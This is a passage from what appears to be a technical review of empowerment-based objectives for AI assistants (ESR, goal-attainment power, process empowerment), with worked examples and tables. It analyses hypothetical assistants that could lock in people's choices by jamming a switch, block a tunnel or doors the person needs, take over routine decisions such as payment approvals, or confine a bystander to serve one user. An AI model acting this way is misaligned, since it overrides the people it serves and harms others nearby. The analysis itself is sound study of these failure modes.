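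Errors in $\hat\pi$ affect the assistant more directly. If the model is too uncertain, for instance because a programmer has unusual habits, the assistant stops early and leaves them to type text that is routine for them. If it is too confident, the assistant keeps writing when the programmer has a real decision to make. Suppose a programmer chooses equally often between two designs, but $\hat\pi$ gives the first a probability of 95%. The true entropy is 1 bit. The one-sample estimate is 0.07 bits when the programmer chose the first design and 4.32 when they chose the second, or 2.2 on average. Although the average overstates the programmer's uncertainty, the method applies its threshold to each example separately. The half of the examples in which the programmer chose the first design pass, and from these the assistant learns to make the choice for them.

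More accurate predictions create a different problem, which is that they leave the person less to do. The researchers deliberately withheld the problem statement from $\hat\pi$, the model of the programmer, which saw only the code written so far. With the problem statement, $\hat\pi$ could have predicted much more of the solution, and the assistant would have learned to write more of it. Empower therefore leaves code to the programmer partly because $\hat\pi$ has limited information. It would leave less as $\hat\pi$ improved, and nothing if $\hat\pi$ predicted the programmer perfectly.

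This matters more outside programming. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could automatically take actions that the person would predictably have taken. A manager who approves 99 of every 100 payments has an action entropy of only 0.08 bits. By this standard, an assistant could approve payments for the manager, even though the manager reviews them to catch the one in 100 that should be rejected.

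### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham start from what a person could achieve if they tried. A goal $g$ is a set of states that would satisfy the person. For each possible goal, the assistant uses its human model to predict how the person would act if they had that goal, and then computes

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

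If the episode ends without reaching the goal, $C_g$ is 0. The result is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted by $\gamma_h$ for each step it takes. Goal-attainment power combines these values across all possible goals:

$$\text{power}(s) = \log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has a power of $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as their capacity. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable access to a few goals counts for more than a slight chance at many. With $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, a person who ends up at one of $k$ goals purely by chance has a power of $-\log_2 k$ bits.

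Consider two exits, with a one-in-ten chance that the person ends up at the exit they didn't head for. If they always head for the exit they want, $C_g$ is 0.9 for each exit, ignoring discounting, and their power is $\log_2(0.81+0.81)$, or 0.70 bits. If they head for the wrong exit three times in ten, $C_g$ falls to $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1 = 0.66$, and their power falls to −0.20 bits. (The full definition always includes a goal that the current state satisfies, so power can't be negative. The example leaves that goal out.)

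| Person | Counting end states | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants each exit half the time, no mistakes | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Wants each exit half the time, heads for the wrong one 30% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.20 |
| Always wants the same exit, no mistakes | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.70 |

Only goal-attainment power changes when the person makes mistakes. The confused person still heads for each exit half the time, so their actions have as much influence as before, even though they often get something they didn't want. Effective empowerment is lower for the person who always wants the same exit.

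For a single choice in which each outcome is a separate goal, Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure, power, is at least as large as capacity if the person is fully rational and $\zeta$ is 1. If $\zeta$ is larger, a fully rational person's power is at least as large as a version of capacity with a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. These bounds can fail for people who make mistakes. With $\zeta = 1$, the person who always heads for the right exit has a power of 0.85 bits and the confused person has 0.40, while capacity is 0.53 for both.

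### Fewer options and more questions

A model that includes mistakes can make it worthwhile to offer less choice. Take a Boltzmann-rational person who wants one of $k$ items on a menu. They pick the right one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, which falls as the menu grows. The menu size that gives them the most power is approximately

$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, goal-attainment power peaks at 1.09 bits with about six items. With fifty items, it would fall to −0.22 bits, though capacity would rise to 5.64 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity would therefore keep adding items, while one that maximizes goal-attainment power would stop at about six.

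For the same reason, the assistant has an incentive to check commands. In another of the paper's examples, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time at each step and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If the assistant obeys at once, the discounted chance of getting the intended result is 89%. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers differ, the chance rises to 96%. Asking twice gives a slightly lower chance than asking once because of the delay. An assistant that maximizes capacity has no reason to ask, because capacity doesn't account for mistakes.

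These benefits depend on an accurate human model. If the assistant assumes $\beta = 2$ for someone whose true value is 3, it offers them six items when 19 would be best, and they lose about 0.46 bits. An assistant that underestimates people will restrict them and still compute a high score. The list of goals also matters, because splitting one goal into many slight variations gives it more weight in the sum. Heitzig and Potham offer proofs and hypotheses about small, stylized situations and leave tests with people to future work.

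### When people adapt to the assistant

People change their habits when they get help, and an assistant that learns from their behaviour will learn the new habits. Suppose someone takes the lift 80% of the time and the stairs 20%, and the two lead to different parts of a building. Their action entropy is 0.72 bits, which is the most that an ESR assistant could lose if the stairs became blocked. As the assistant makes the lift more convenient, the person uses the stairs less. At 10% the possible loss is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. The assistant therefore has less and less reason to keep the stairs clear, and if they become blocked, the person can't go back to using them.

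The training loop in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeatedly collects new behaviour, so it would follow such changes. The paper describes the ideal result as an equilibrium in which the person responds as well as they can to the assistant, and the assistant maximizes the person's influence, given that response. But an equilibrium in which the person has stopped using the stairs and the assistant has stopped maintaining them may be just as stable as one in which both continue.

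Empower could drift in a similar way if developers retrained it on programs that people had written with its help. A similar model would have written part of those programs, so $\hat\pi$ would assign a high probability to more of their text. More text would then fall below the threshold, and the next assistant would learn to write longer stretches.

Capacity and AvE's random walk avoid this feedback because they don't depend on what people usually do, so an assistant can't raise either score by changing someone's habits. For the same reason, neither score falls when a person forgets how to do something for themselves, as long as the list of available actions stays the same.

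Heitzig and Potham allow people to respond to the assistant's past actions but not to its policy, which people can't see. If the state records a person's skills, the assistant can foresee that doing all the cooking will leave them unable to cook, and count that against their future power. If the state omits skills, the loss appears only after the assistant updates its human model, and the update can worsen the loss. If the updated model predicts that the person will fail at cooking, the assistant has a reason to remove that option, so the person never practises and the prediction comes true. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some predictions will influence what they predict. They also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

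Even an assistant that foresees a person losing a skill may have little incentive to prevent it, because a person with a reliable robot cook can still get dinner. Heitzig and Potham suggest building in a small chance at each step that the robot will stop working. The assistant would then have to account for evenings when the person must cook without the robot.

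## How does the time horizon change what the assistant does?

An assistant that expects the robot cook to break down next month will prepare for it only if next month counts towards its reward. The influence window sets how far ahead the effects of the person's actions count, and the planning horizon sets how far ahead the assistant adds up the person's future influence. Lengthening either one brings its own problems. In ESR, which uses one number for both, a longer horizon can reward the assistant for making a person's choices permanent.

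### A door three steps away

Suppose a person stands at the closed end of a corridor three squares long. A locked door at the other end leads to a room of five by five squares, which the person could enter on their third step if the robot unlocked the door. The person can move or stay put, and nothing is random.

| Influence window | Capacity, door locked | Capacity, door unlocked | Gain from unlocking |
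|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| 3 steps | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 4 steps | 1.58 bits | 2.81 bits | 1.22 bits |
| 9 steps or more | 1.58 bits | 4.81 bits | 3.22 bits |

With a two-step window, the robot has no reason to unlock the door or to avoid locking it. Salge and colleagues point out that over a single step, an agent in a cell with walls one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. They add that something just beyond the window could completely change the value of a state.

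A very long window creates a different problem by giving every position the same score. Once the door is open, the person can get from any of the 28 squares to any other within nine steps, so every square scores 4.81 bits. The robot would gain nothing by carrying the person from the end of the corridor to the middle of the room.

This is a serious weakness in an assistant, because much of the help people want is saving time. Suppose the person could also enter the room by a back route that takes 20 steps. With a window of 40 steps, they can reach every square whether or not the door is locked, so the robot gets no reward for unlocking it. The robot would remove permanent barriers but ignore a detour the person has to make every day.

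Recording too much detail in the state can also make all positions score the same. If the state includes a log of every move the person attempts, each sequence of moves ends in a different state. With five possible moves per step, empowerment over ten steps is then 23.2 bits everywhere, even for someone with blocks on all four sides.

### Blending short and long windows

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) found in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* that, for agents that raise their own empowerment, the best horizon depends on the environment. They mapped empowerment across a grid world using horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map was almost uniform. They then trained agents to seek high empowerment and retrained a copy for every possible goal square. The initial training gave less of a head start when the horizon was too short or too long.

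Their remedy is to add up the capacities for all window lengths, giving longer windows less weight:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{n\ge 1}\lambda^{n-1}\,\mathcal{E}_n(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_n$ is the capacity over $n$ steps, and the sum runs up to the episode length. The agents' results depended strongly on $n$ when the researchers used a single window, but hardly depended on $\lambda$, which they fixed at 0.95.

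Schneider and colleagues did not train assistants, but a robot maximizing the sum would have a reason to open the door even though the person could use the back way. Suppose we count only whether the person ends up inside or outside the room, and let the sum run indefinitely. With the door locked, the person has 1 bit for every window of 20 steps or more, and the sum is 7.5. With the door unlocked, they have 1 bit for every window of three steps or more, and the sum is 18.1.

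In some systems, the designer may not have to choose a time horizon. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) solves the case of linear systems with a limit on the power of the control signal, and finds that a characteristic horizon can emerge from the dynamics alone. A household is not a linear system, so an assistant's designer still has to pick a window or a weighting.

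### Why long windows cost so much

The discounted sum includes a capacity for every window length, and the long windows are the hardest to compute. Capacity can't be computed with the recursion that makes ordinary rewards easy to handle over long periods, because different routes can lead to the same place.

Suppose a person can step into room A or room B, and each room has two exits. The person's one-step capacity is 1 bit in either room. If all four exits lead to different places, the two-step capacity is 2 bits. If both rooms lead to the same two places, it is 1 bit. The one-step capacities are the same in both cases, so no formula could calculate the two-step capacity from them alone. The program has to track where every sequence of actions ends.

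A different measure, directed information, does have a recursion, derived in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017). Directed information counts the person's influence on each state along the way as well as on the last. In the example with two rooms, the person makes one visible choice at each step, so directed information is 2 bits whether or not the exits lead to the same places.

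The easier calculation therefore changes what an assistant would maximize. A person confined to two squares can choose between them at every step, for a total of 100 bits over 100 steps. Someone who can move once to any of a thousand towns, and must then stay there, has about 10 bits. With a long window, an assistant that maximized directed information would give people many trivial choices rather than one important one.

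Other methods speed up the search without changing the empowerment measure. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) does this only for discrete, deterministic worlds. An assistant that works with people also has to handle chance events, which cause more trouble as the time horizon grows.

### Allowing for reactions

Capacity in its original form assumes that the person fixes a whole sequence of actions in advance. This matters little over one or two steps. But suppose someone crossing a windy bridge must lean left or right at every step, depending on a gust they notice only when it arrives. A fixed plan gets three gusts right one time in eight and ten gusts right one time in 1,024, while someone who can react gets across every time. The longer the window, the more the original measure underestimates what people can do in an uncertain world.

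In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) replaced fixed action sequences with policies that respond to each new observation. They call this measure process empowerment and compute it with an extended Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves the policy for each step in turn until the values settle. In a deterministic world, process empowerment equals the original measure, because the actions already determine the observations.

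They tested it on agents that move towards states where their own empowerment is higher. In one grid world, a bridge three squares long crosses deadly water to a large open area, and a random gust sometimes moves the agent to a neighbouring square. Under the original measure, empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge, so the agent stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, so the agent crosses.

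In a second test, a simple controller pushed the agent down a hallway towards a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, and the agent could also act to raise its empowerment over three steps. Without noise, both the original measure and process empowerment steered it around the obstacle. When 20% of moves were random, only process empowerment did. On a small racetrack with a controller that sometimes pushed the agent off the course, the original measure almost completely failed at 25% noise, while process empowerment kept the agent on the track.

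An assistant that maximizes the original measure could be too protective. If it assumes people can't react to a gust, it has a reason to keep them off the bridge and little reason to improve anything on the far side. Process empowerment accounts for people's ability to be careful.

However, the formula also gives them credit for some of the noise. It measures how well the person's actions and the observations along the way together predict the final state. In a world where each state depends only on the previous state and action, this reduces to

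$$I(S_T;\,S_{T-1},A_{T-1}\mid s_0) = H(S_T\mid s_0) - H(S_T\mid S_{T-1},A_{T-1})$$

The second term subtracts only the noise in the last step. If a machine rolls a die at every step, the formula correctly gives the person a score of zero. But if the machine rolls once at the start and leaves the die on the table, the state just before the end reveals the final face, so the person scores 2.58 bits for something they did not affect. A robot rewarded with this measure could increase its reward by making one random change early in the window and then leaving the result in place.

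Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that process empowerment includes noise from the process. They describe a version that would still let the agent react to events but count only the influence of its actions, though they don't yet have a comparable algorithm for it. In the bridge world, the gap between process empowerment and the original measure widened as the wind grew stronger. Part of that gap may be noise that the formula counts as influence, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much control the ability to react adds.

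Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, arrives at the same expression while looking for a way to estimate influence over several steps with little computation. He replaces the effect of the whole action sequence with the effect of the last state and action, which is exact only for a window of one step. This simplification suits a robot that has to act quickly, but over longer windows it can count the lasting results of chance as control.

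The computation needed for process empowerment still grows exponentially with the length of the window, although a computer can update the policies for different steps in parallel. Tiomkin and colleagues hope to extend the method to continuous worlds, where an approximation has already greatly reduced the computation needed for the original measure.

### How far ahead the assistant plans

Even with a suitable window, an assistant may ignore a gain that takes several moves to achieve. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tests this by comparing the standard ESR assistant, which has a discount factor of 0.9, with a greedy one whose discount factor is 0. The greedy assistant, which takes whichever action gives the person the most influence at that moment, did far worse.

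The paper's appendix describes a change in the discount that the learning algorithm applies to future rewards, but mentions none in the influence window, which is how far ahead the program looks for the effects of the person's actions. If only the discount changed, the comparison shows that planning ahead helps when the window stays the same. It doesn't show that a longer window helps, or that a discount factor above 0.9 would work better.

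Planning ahead also makes an assistant willing to take influence away from the person for a while. Suppose someone has 1 bit of influence at every step, and the assistant could rebuild their surroundings so that they had 2 bits at every step from then on. During the work, which lasts $n$ steps, they would have none. The assistant gains from rebuilding if

$$\frac{2\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma^n > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

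A greedy assistant would never start a task that first leaves the person without any influence. An assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 would accept up to 6 steps without influence for the person, and one with 0.99 would accept up to 68. The same calculation gives the longest an assistant would spend acquiring resources before it helps anyone.

The sum doesn't require the person to agree to the trade, and it doesn't protect someone who has an urgent need during the work. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists shifts of power between points in time among the likely effects of its objective, and compares them with the effects of maximizing total welfare. The objective has separate discount factors for the person and the assistant. Lowering the person's factor emphasizes goals they can reach soon, while lowering the assistant's emphasizes the power the person will have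 in the near future.

### The theorem for long horizons

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the main theoretical argument for ESR, a theorem that links effective empowerment to reward. The theorem holds only when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Average reward can't exceed 1 on the paper's scale, so the theorem implies that effective empowerment is at most $(\beta/e)^2$ nats, where $\beta$ is how rational the person is. The theorem also assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a randomly drawn goal, and that for at least one combination of human and robot behaviour, every state has some chance of occurring after the starting state. The paper calls this last assumption ergodicity.

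The proof first lets $\gamma$ approach 1. The future state that ESR draws then lies further and further ahead, until the present state and action no longer affect it. Only the person's goal still connects the present action to that future state, because it shapes both what they do now and where they spend their time later. The proof can therefore show that effective empowerment is at most the information that actions give about the goal.

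The ergodicity assumption, as written, is too weak for this argument. Suppose a switch starts in a neutral position, and at each step the person can wait or permanently lock it on or off. Every position has some chance of occurring after the start, so the assumption holds, but the switch's position in the distant future still depends on which way the person locked it. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, effective empowerment approaches 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, however rational the person is. The theorem's limit is only 0.14 nats when $\beta$ is 1, and it fails for every $\beta$ below about 2.3.

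Ergodicity usually also means that a system can get back from any state to any other, which would rule out the lock. With that stronger assumption, the present's influence on the distant future does fade, and the first step of the proof works. But ESR then no longer measures influence at long horizons. Suppose someone sets a lamp to their favourite colour at every step, and the assistant doesn't know which of two colours they prefer. Their first choice reveals the colour and so predicts the lamp's state far into the future, which gives 1 bit. If someone else had made that first choice for them, the later states would have been the same. The person's preference causes both the first choice and the later states, just as rain causes both umbrellas and wet streets.

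### A switch that jams

If the effect of the present action disappears in the distant future, the measured influence of a person who has no fixed goal should fade as the horizon grows. A switch that the person randomly sets on or off with equal probability at every step is simple enough to check by hand. ESR compares the current setting with the switch's position $K$ steps later, where $K = k$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$ for $k \geq 1$.

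With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the program samples the next state 10% of the time, when the switch is still as the person has just set it. The other 90% of the time, the person has set the switch again in between, so its position matches the current setting only by chance, half the time. The sampled position and the current setting therefore agree with probability 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, which corresponds to 0.0072 bits. Summing over all future steps with the same discount multiplies this by ten, giving 0.072 bits. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the probability of agreement is 0.505 and the total is 0.0072 bits. Making the horizon ten times as long reduces the score to a tenth, although the person completely controls the switch at every step in both cases.

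Now suppose the robot jams the switch after the person's first choice. That choice earns 1 bit because it determines every later position, and later choices earn nothing because they have no effect. The total is 1 bit for any $\gamma$, which is about 14 times the working switch's score at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 139 times its score at $\gamma = 0.99$. An ESR assistant that could jam the switch would have a strong incentive to do so.

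People rarely flip switches at random, so the table also shows someone who changes the setting on only one step in a hundred. All figures are discounted totals in bits.

| Person | Switch | $\gamma$ = 0.9 | $\gamma$ = 0.99 | $\gamma$ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Keeps working | 0.072 | 0.0072 | 0.00072 |
| Chooses at random | Jams after the first step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes it 1% of the time | Keeps working | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.065 |
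| Changes it 1% of the time | Jams after the first step | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

For the second person, jamming the switch is the worse option at 0.9 and 0.99. Their first action is easy to predict, so making it permanent yields only 0.081 bits, while the effect of an occasional change lasts long enough to count. At 0.999, even their settings don't last long compared with the window, and jamming becomes the better option. The incentive to make choices permanent is therefore strongest when the person's next choice is uncertain and the horizon is much longer than the time they usually keep to a decision.

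Rewarding lasting effects has some merit. If the wind keeps scattering someone's papers, sorting them has no lasting effect, and an assistant that closes the window helps that person. But ESR treats a person who changes their own mind the same way it treats the wind, because both make the person's present action a poor guide to the future.

The paper's safety warning is that assistants should not stand in the way of decisions that reduce people's options, such as a family's decision to have a child, which leaves them fewer options for holidays. With a long horizon, an ESR assistant might make the opposite error and push people into commitments when they would rather keep their options open.

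### Measures that keep the switch working

The problem comes from crediting one action with a distant outcome that the person's later actions can still change. Maximizing over the person's behaviour isn't enough to avoid this. If the assistant maximized over only the current action, and the person kept choosing at random afterwards, the best distribution would already be to choose each setting half the time. The working switch would therefore still total 0.072 bits at 0.9.

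Measuring capacity over whole sequences of actions does avoid this problem. A person who can plan ten steps can choose the switch's final position, so a working switch is worth 1 bit at every step and a jammed one is worth 0. If the switch keeps working, the discounted total is 10 bits with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 bits with 0.99. If it jams after the first choice, the total is 1 bit. *Keep Your Options Open* describes capacity as a measure of potential rather than actual information flow, and here the person keeps the potential to set the switch again no matter how often they use it.

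Schneider and colleagues' sum over window lengths also favours the working switch, because it adds up capacities over sequences. So do process empowerment, which equals capacity in this deterministic example, and directed information, which counts each choice's immediate effect.

Goal-attainment power gives the same result for a different reason. If the possible goals are "on" and "off", a person with a working switch has already reached one and can reach the other in one step. With a discount of 0.99 for the person and the recommended exponent of 2, their power is $\log_2(1+0.99^2)$, or 0.99 bits. After the switch jams, they can reach only one goal and their power is 0. The assistant has its own discount, so designers can lengthen its planning horizon without changing either figure.

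ESR could also use separate discounts for drawing future states and for planning. If the program drew future states with a discount of 0.5 and the assistant planned with 0.99, the working switch would total 18.9 bits and the jammed one would still total 1 bit, so the assistant would leave the working switch alone. But only a quarter of the states drawn with a discount of 0.5 would lie three or more steps ahead, so the assistant would have less reason to unlock the door at the end of the corridor.

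## Which failures remain when empowerment is computed exactly?

An ESR assistant has an incentive to jam a switch because of how the method samples future states. That incentive disappears when empowerment is computed as the exact capacity over whole action sequences, but other failures remain. The best place to look for them is a small deterministic world, where empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes and no estimator distorts it. Even there, some apparent faults of the objective come from the designer's choice of influence window and state variables.

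### From reaching goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ask what a high score on one measure of power guarantees about another. They compare goal-attainment power, which combines a person's chances of reaching each possible goal, with empowerment, and place two other quantities between them. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal, $G$, and the path of states that follows, $\xi$. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. The other quantity is the directed information from the person's real actions to the path. For $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which the same path can satisfy, they prove that

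$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi\mid s) \le I(A_h\to\xi\mid s) \le \mathcal{E}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the closed-loop version of empowerment, in which the person can react to events. It measures the person's influence on the whole path. It is at least as large as the directed information, just as capacity is at least as large as effective empowerment. Directed information is at least as large as goal revelation, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

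The floor, $B$, comes from a guessing argument. If people usually get what they are after, an observer can guess the goal by checking which goal the path satisfied. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the error rate of a guess to the information behind it, then gives

$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $e$ is the highest error rate consistent with the person's goal-attainment power and $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. (If $e$ is worse than random guessing, $B$ is 0.) Suppose someone can reach any of four goals 90% of the time. With no discounting and an exponent $\zeta$ of 1, $e$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 1.37 bits. The person's empowerment must therefore be at least 1.37 bits.

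People with a great deal of empowerment may still be unable to reach any of their goals, even though reaching a goal requires some empowerment.

### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person who wants to enter one of four rooms. The person also has a board of seven switches that do nothing except change position. The robot can make either the doors or the switches respond, but not both. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait.

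With the board on, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step, which gives $8^3 = 512$ distinguishable paths over three steps, or 9 bits. With the doors working, the person can enter one of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and stay there, or never enter one. That makes 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes exact empowerment will turn on the board and leave every door shut.

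| Measure | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, counting the whole path | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, counting only the final state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Effective empowerment of someone who heads straight for a room | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the desired room | 0% | 100% |

The result also holds if only final states are counted. Three steps are enough to set the board to 64 different patterns, while the doors lead to only five final positions, including the hall. With two switches instead of seven, the board would still give 27 paths, more than the doors' 13. With a thousand switches, it would score 29.9 bits.

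Effective empowerment favours opening the doors here, because someone who keeps trying a locked door influences nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues nevertheless count ESR among the methods their result threatens. ESR would fail if the person got bored and played with the switches. Someone who chose at random among the eight results at each step would have 9 bits of effective empowerment, which would give the robot a reason to keep the doors shut.

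A designer could leave the switches out of the state, and the board would then score 0. But the designer would have to know that nobody cares about them, which is part of what goal inference is meant to find out. In a real house, there is no obvious limit to such details. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, for example, that people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies.

Their paper states that the language model Claude drafted the text and did the derivations under one author's direction. The counts behind this example can be checked by hand and are correct.

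### An interface that delivers the wrong goal

The robot with the switchboard prefers a useless interface to a useful one. In another case, it rates them equally. Suppose a machine serves tea or coffee, and a customer is equally likely to want either. The machine delivers the requested drink 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. An observer learns what the customer wanted whenever a drink appears and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each button produces the other drink, the customer never gets the right one. But an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the customer wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits.

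Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any rearrangement of goals and outcomes. Suppose that pursuing one goal never led to a different one before the rearrangement, and that pursuing each goal now leads to the outcome of another. Every goal's chance of success then falls to zero, but the mutual information stays the same. No function of the mutual information can therefore guarantee that people reach their goals, however accurately a program estimates that information. Permuted key bindings are a one-step version of the same problem.

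The proof assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button. Real customers would notice the swap after a cup or two and press the other one. The result is therefore less alarming for a machine with two buttons than for an assistant that responds to thousands of different requests, each of which people would have to relearn. An assistant that maximizes mutual information alone is indifferent to swapping the wires, so if its reward included anything else, even a small advantage there could decide whether it swaps them.

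### How often the measures agree

These examples are deliberately extreme. To compare the measures in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose one of eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The person's goal was one of these outcomes, and they always chose the action most likely to achieve it. The researchers calculated empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to within $10^{-8}$ nats, so estimation error was negligible.

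Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the floor $B$ was 0.274. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor in 41.8%.

The agreement is stronger than the paper's comparison to a coin flip suggests, because picking one of 50 states at random would match only 2% of the time. The misses were also small on average, since the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. A robot choosing among these states by empowerment would usually have chosen well.

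But the simulation leaves out the conditions that make empowerment fail. Every outcome is something the person might want, and the person knows which action leads to which outcome. The simulation also lasts only one step and has no robot, only random links between actions and outcomes. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. These figures describe exact empowerment under favourable conditions, and don't indicate how often it would mislead an assistant in a home or an office.

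### Helping one person at another's expense

The cases so far involve one person alone with a robot. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) argued in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* that optimizing one person's empowerment can reduce the influence of others nearby, such as a patient's family or caregivers. The full paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2026), measures how often this happens.

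The experiments use a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square by the shortest path, earn a point, and get a new goal at a random position. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal and earns reward only for the user's empowerment, with an influence window of three steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. For comparison, they trained assistants that infer the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less influence than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

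| What the assistant can do | Maximizing user's empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants, which did much less harm when they maximized empowerment. The problem is therefore common among assistants that serve one person, and maximizing empowerment caused no more harm than the usual alternative.

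The harm took different forms. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another moved boxes from the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap, then stood in the gap until the user came that way.

The percentages depend on the choice of baseline. A baseline assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander, so an assistant that does nothing could count as disempowering them. The measure doesn't separate taking influence away from failing to provide it. It also counts small and large losses alike, so the table shows how often bystanders lost influence but not how much.

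### Does the harm to bystanders depend on the estimator?

The paper defines its score as effective empowerment over a sequence of actions, but the program computes the mutual information between a person's first move and their position after three steps, with all first moves equally likely. To get these positions, it simulates many runs for each possible first move. In each run, the person makes that move and then moves at random, while everyone else moves at random throughout.

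Far from any wall or box, someone who can step in four directions or stay put can reach 25 squares in three moves, so their exact empowerment is 4.64 bits. The program's procedure gives only 0.71 bits, even with unlimited samples, because two of the three moves are random. A door three squares away hardly affects the score. The procedure also assumes that the assistant will wander off, so it may understate what a bystander loses when an assistant stays in a gap.

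Computing empowerment exactly would still leave an incentive to harm bystanders. Suppose two people share a row of eight squares, divided by a partition that only the robot can move, and the time horizon is long enough for each person to cross their own side. With the partition in the middle, each person has four squares and 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot moves it so that its user has seven squares and the bystander has one, the user's empowerment rises to 2.81 bits and the bystander's falls to 0. The robot's objective rewards this move because it includes only the user's empowerment.

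The percentages, though, probably depend on the estimator, especially the 27% for assistants that can freeze people. The paper suggests that these assistants had little reason to freeze the bystander because their score was computed as if the bystander moved at random. But under the exact formula, random movement that gets in the user's way is noise, and removing it raises the score. If a bystander blocks a doorway at random half the time, a user who can choose whether to try the doorway has a capacity of 0.32 bits. Freezing the bystander somewhere else raises it to 1 bit. A more accurate estimator could therefore make this kind of harm more common. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with exact empowerment, so nobody has measured the difference.

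The assistant could instead maximize joint empowerment, the sum of both people's scores. In the row of eight squares, the sum is 4 bits with the partition in the middle and 2.81 bits with the bystander confined to one square, so the robot would choose the middle. The user would then have 2 bits instead of 2.81.

The researchers tested joint empowerment on 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's influence in about half of these and made no significant difference in the rest. Where the bystander's influence rose, it averaged about 2% above its level with a random assistant, according to an earlier version of the paper. Across the 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more.

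Yang and colleagues described their multi-agent extensions in 2025 as empowering one person without harming another. The later results support a more modest claim, since protecting the bystander reduced the user's empowerment. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, and someone has to decide how much weight each person's empowerment gets. With equal weights and ten bystanders, a robot would take one bit of empowerment from its owner to give each bystander 0.11 bits.

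### Goals that use up options

Even a person alone with an assistant may want something that leaves them with fewer options. Du and colleagues acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel.

Suppose a large room has a tunnel in one wall, three squares long with a dead end. In three steps, someone at the entrance can reach 16 squares in the room and three in the tunnel, which gives 4.25 bits of empowerment. Someone at the dead end can reach only four squares, which gives 2 bits. If the robot blocks the tunnel while the person is at the entrance, they can still reach the 16 squares in the room, which gives 4 bits. Blocking the tunnel therefore loses a quarter of a bit for each step the person would have spent at the entrance, but gains 2 bits for each step they would have spent at the dead end. If the robot expects the person to spend the afternoon at the dead end,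 it has a reason to block the tunnel.

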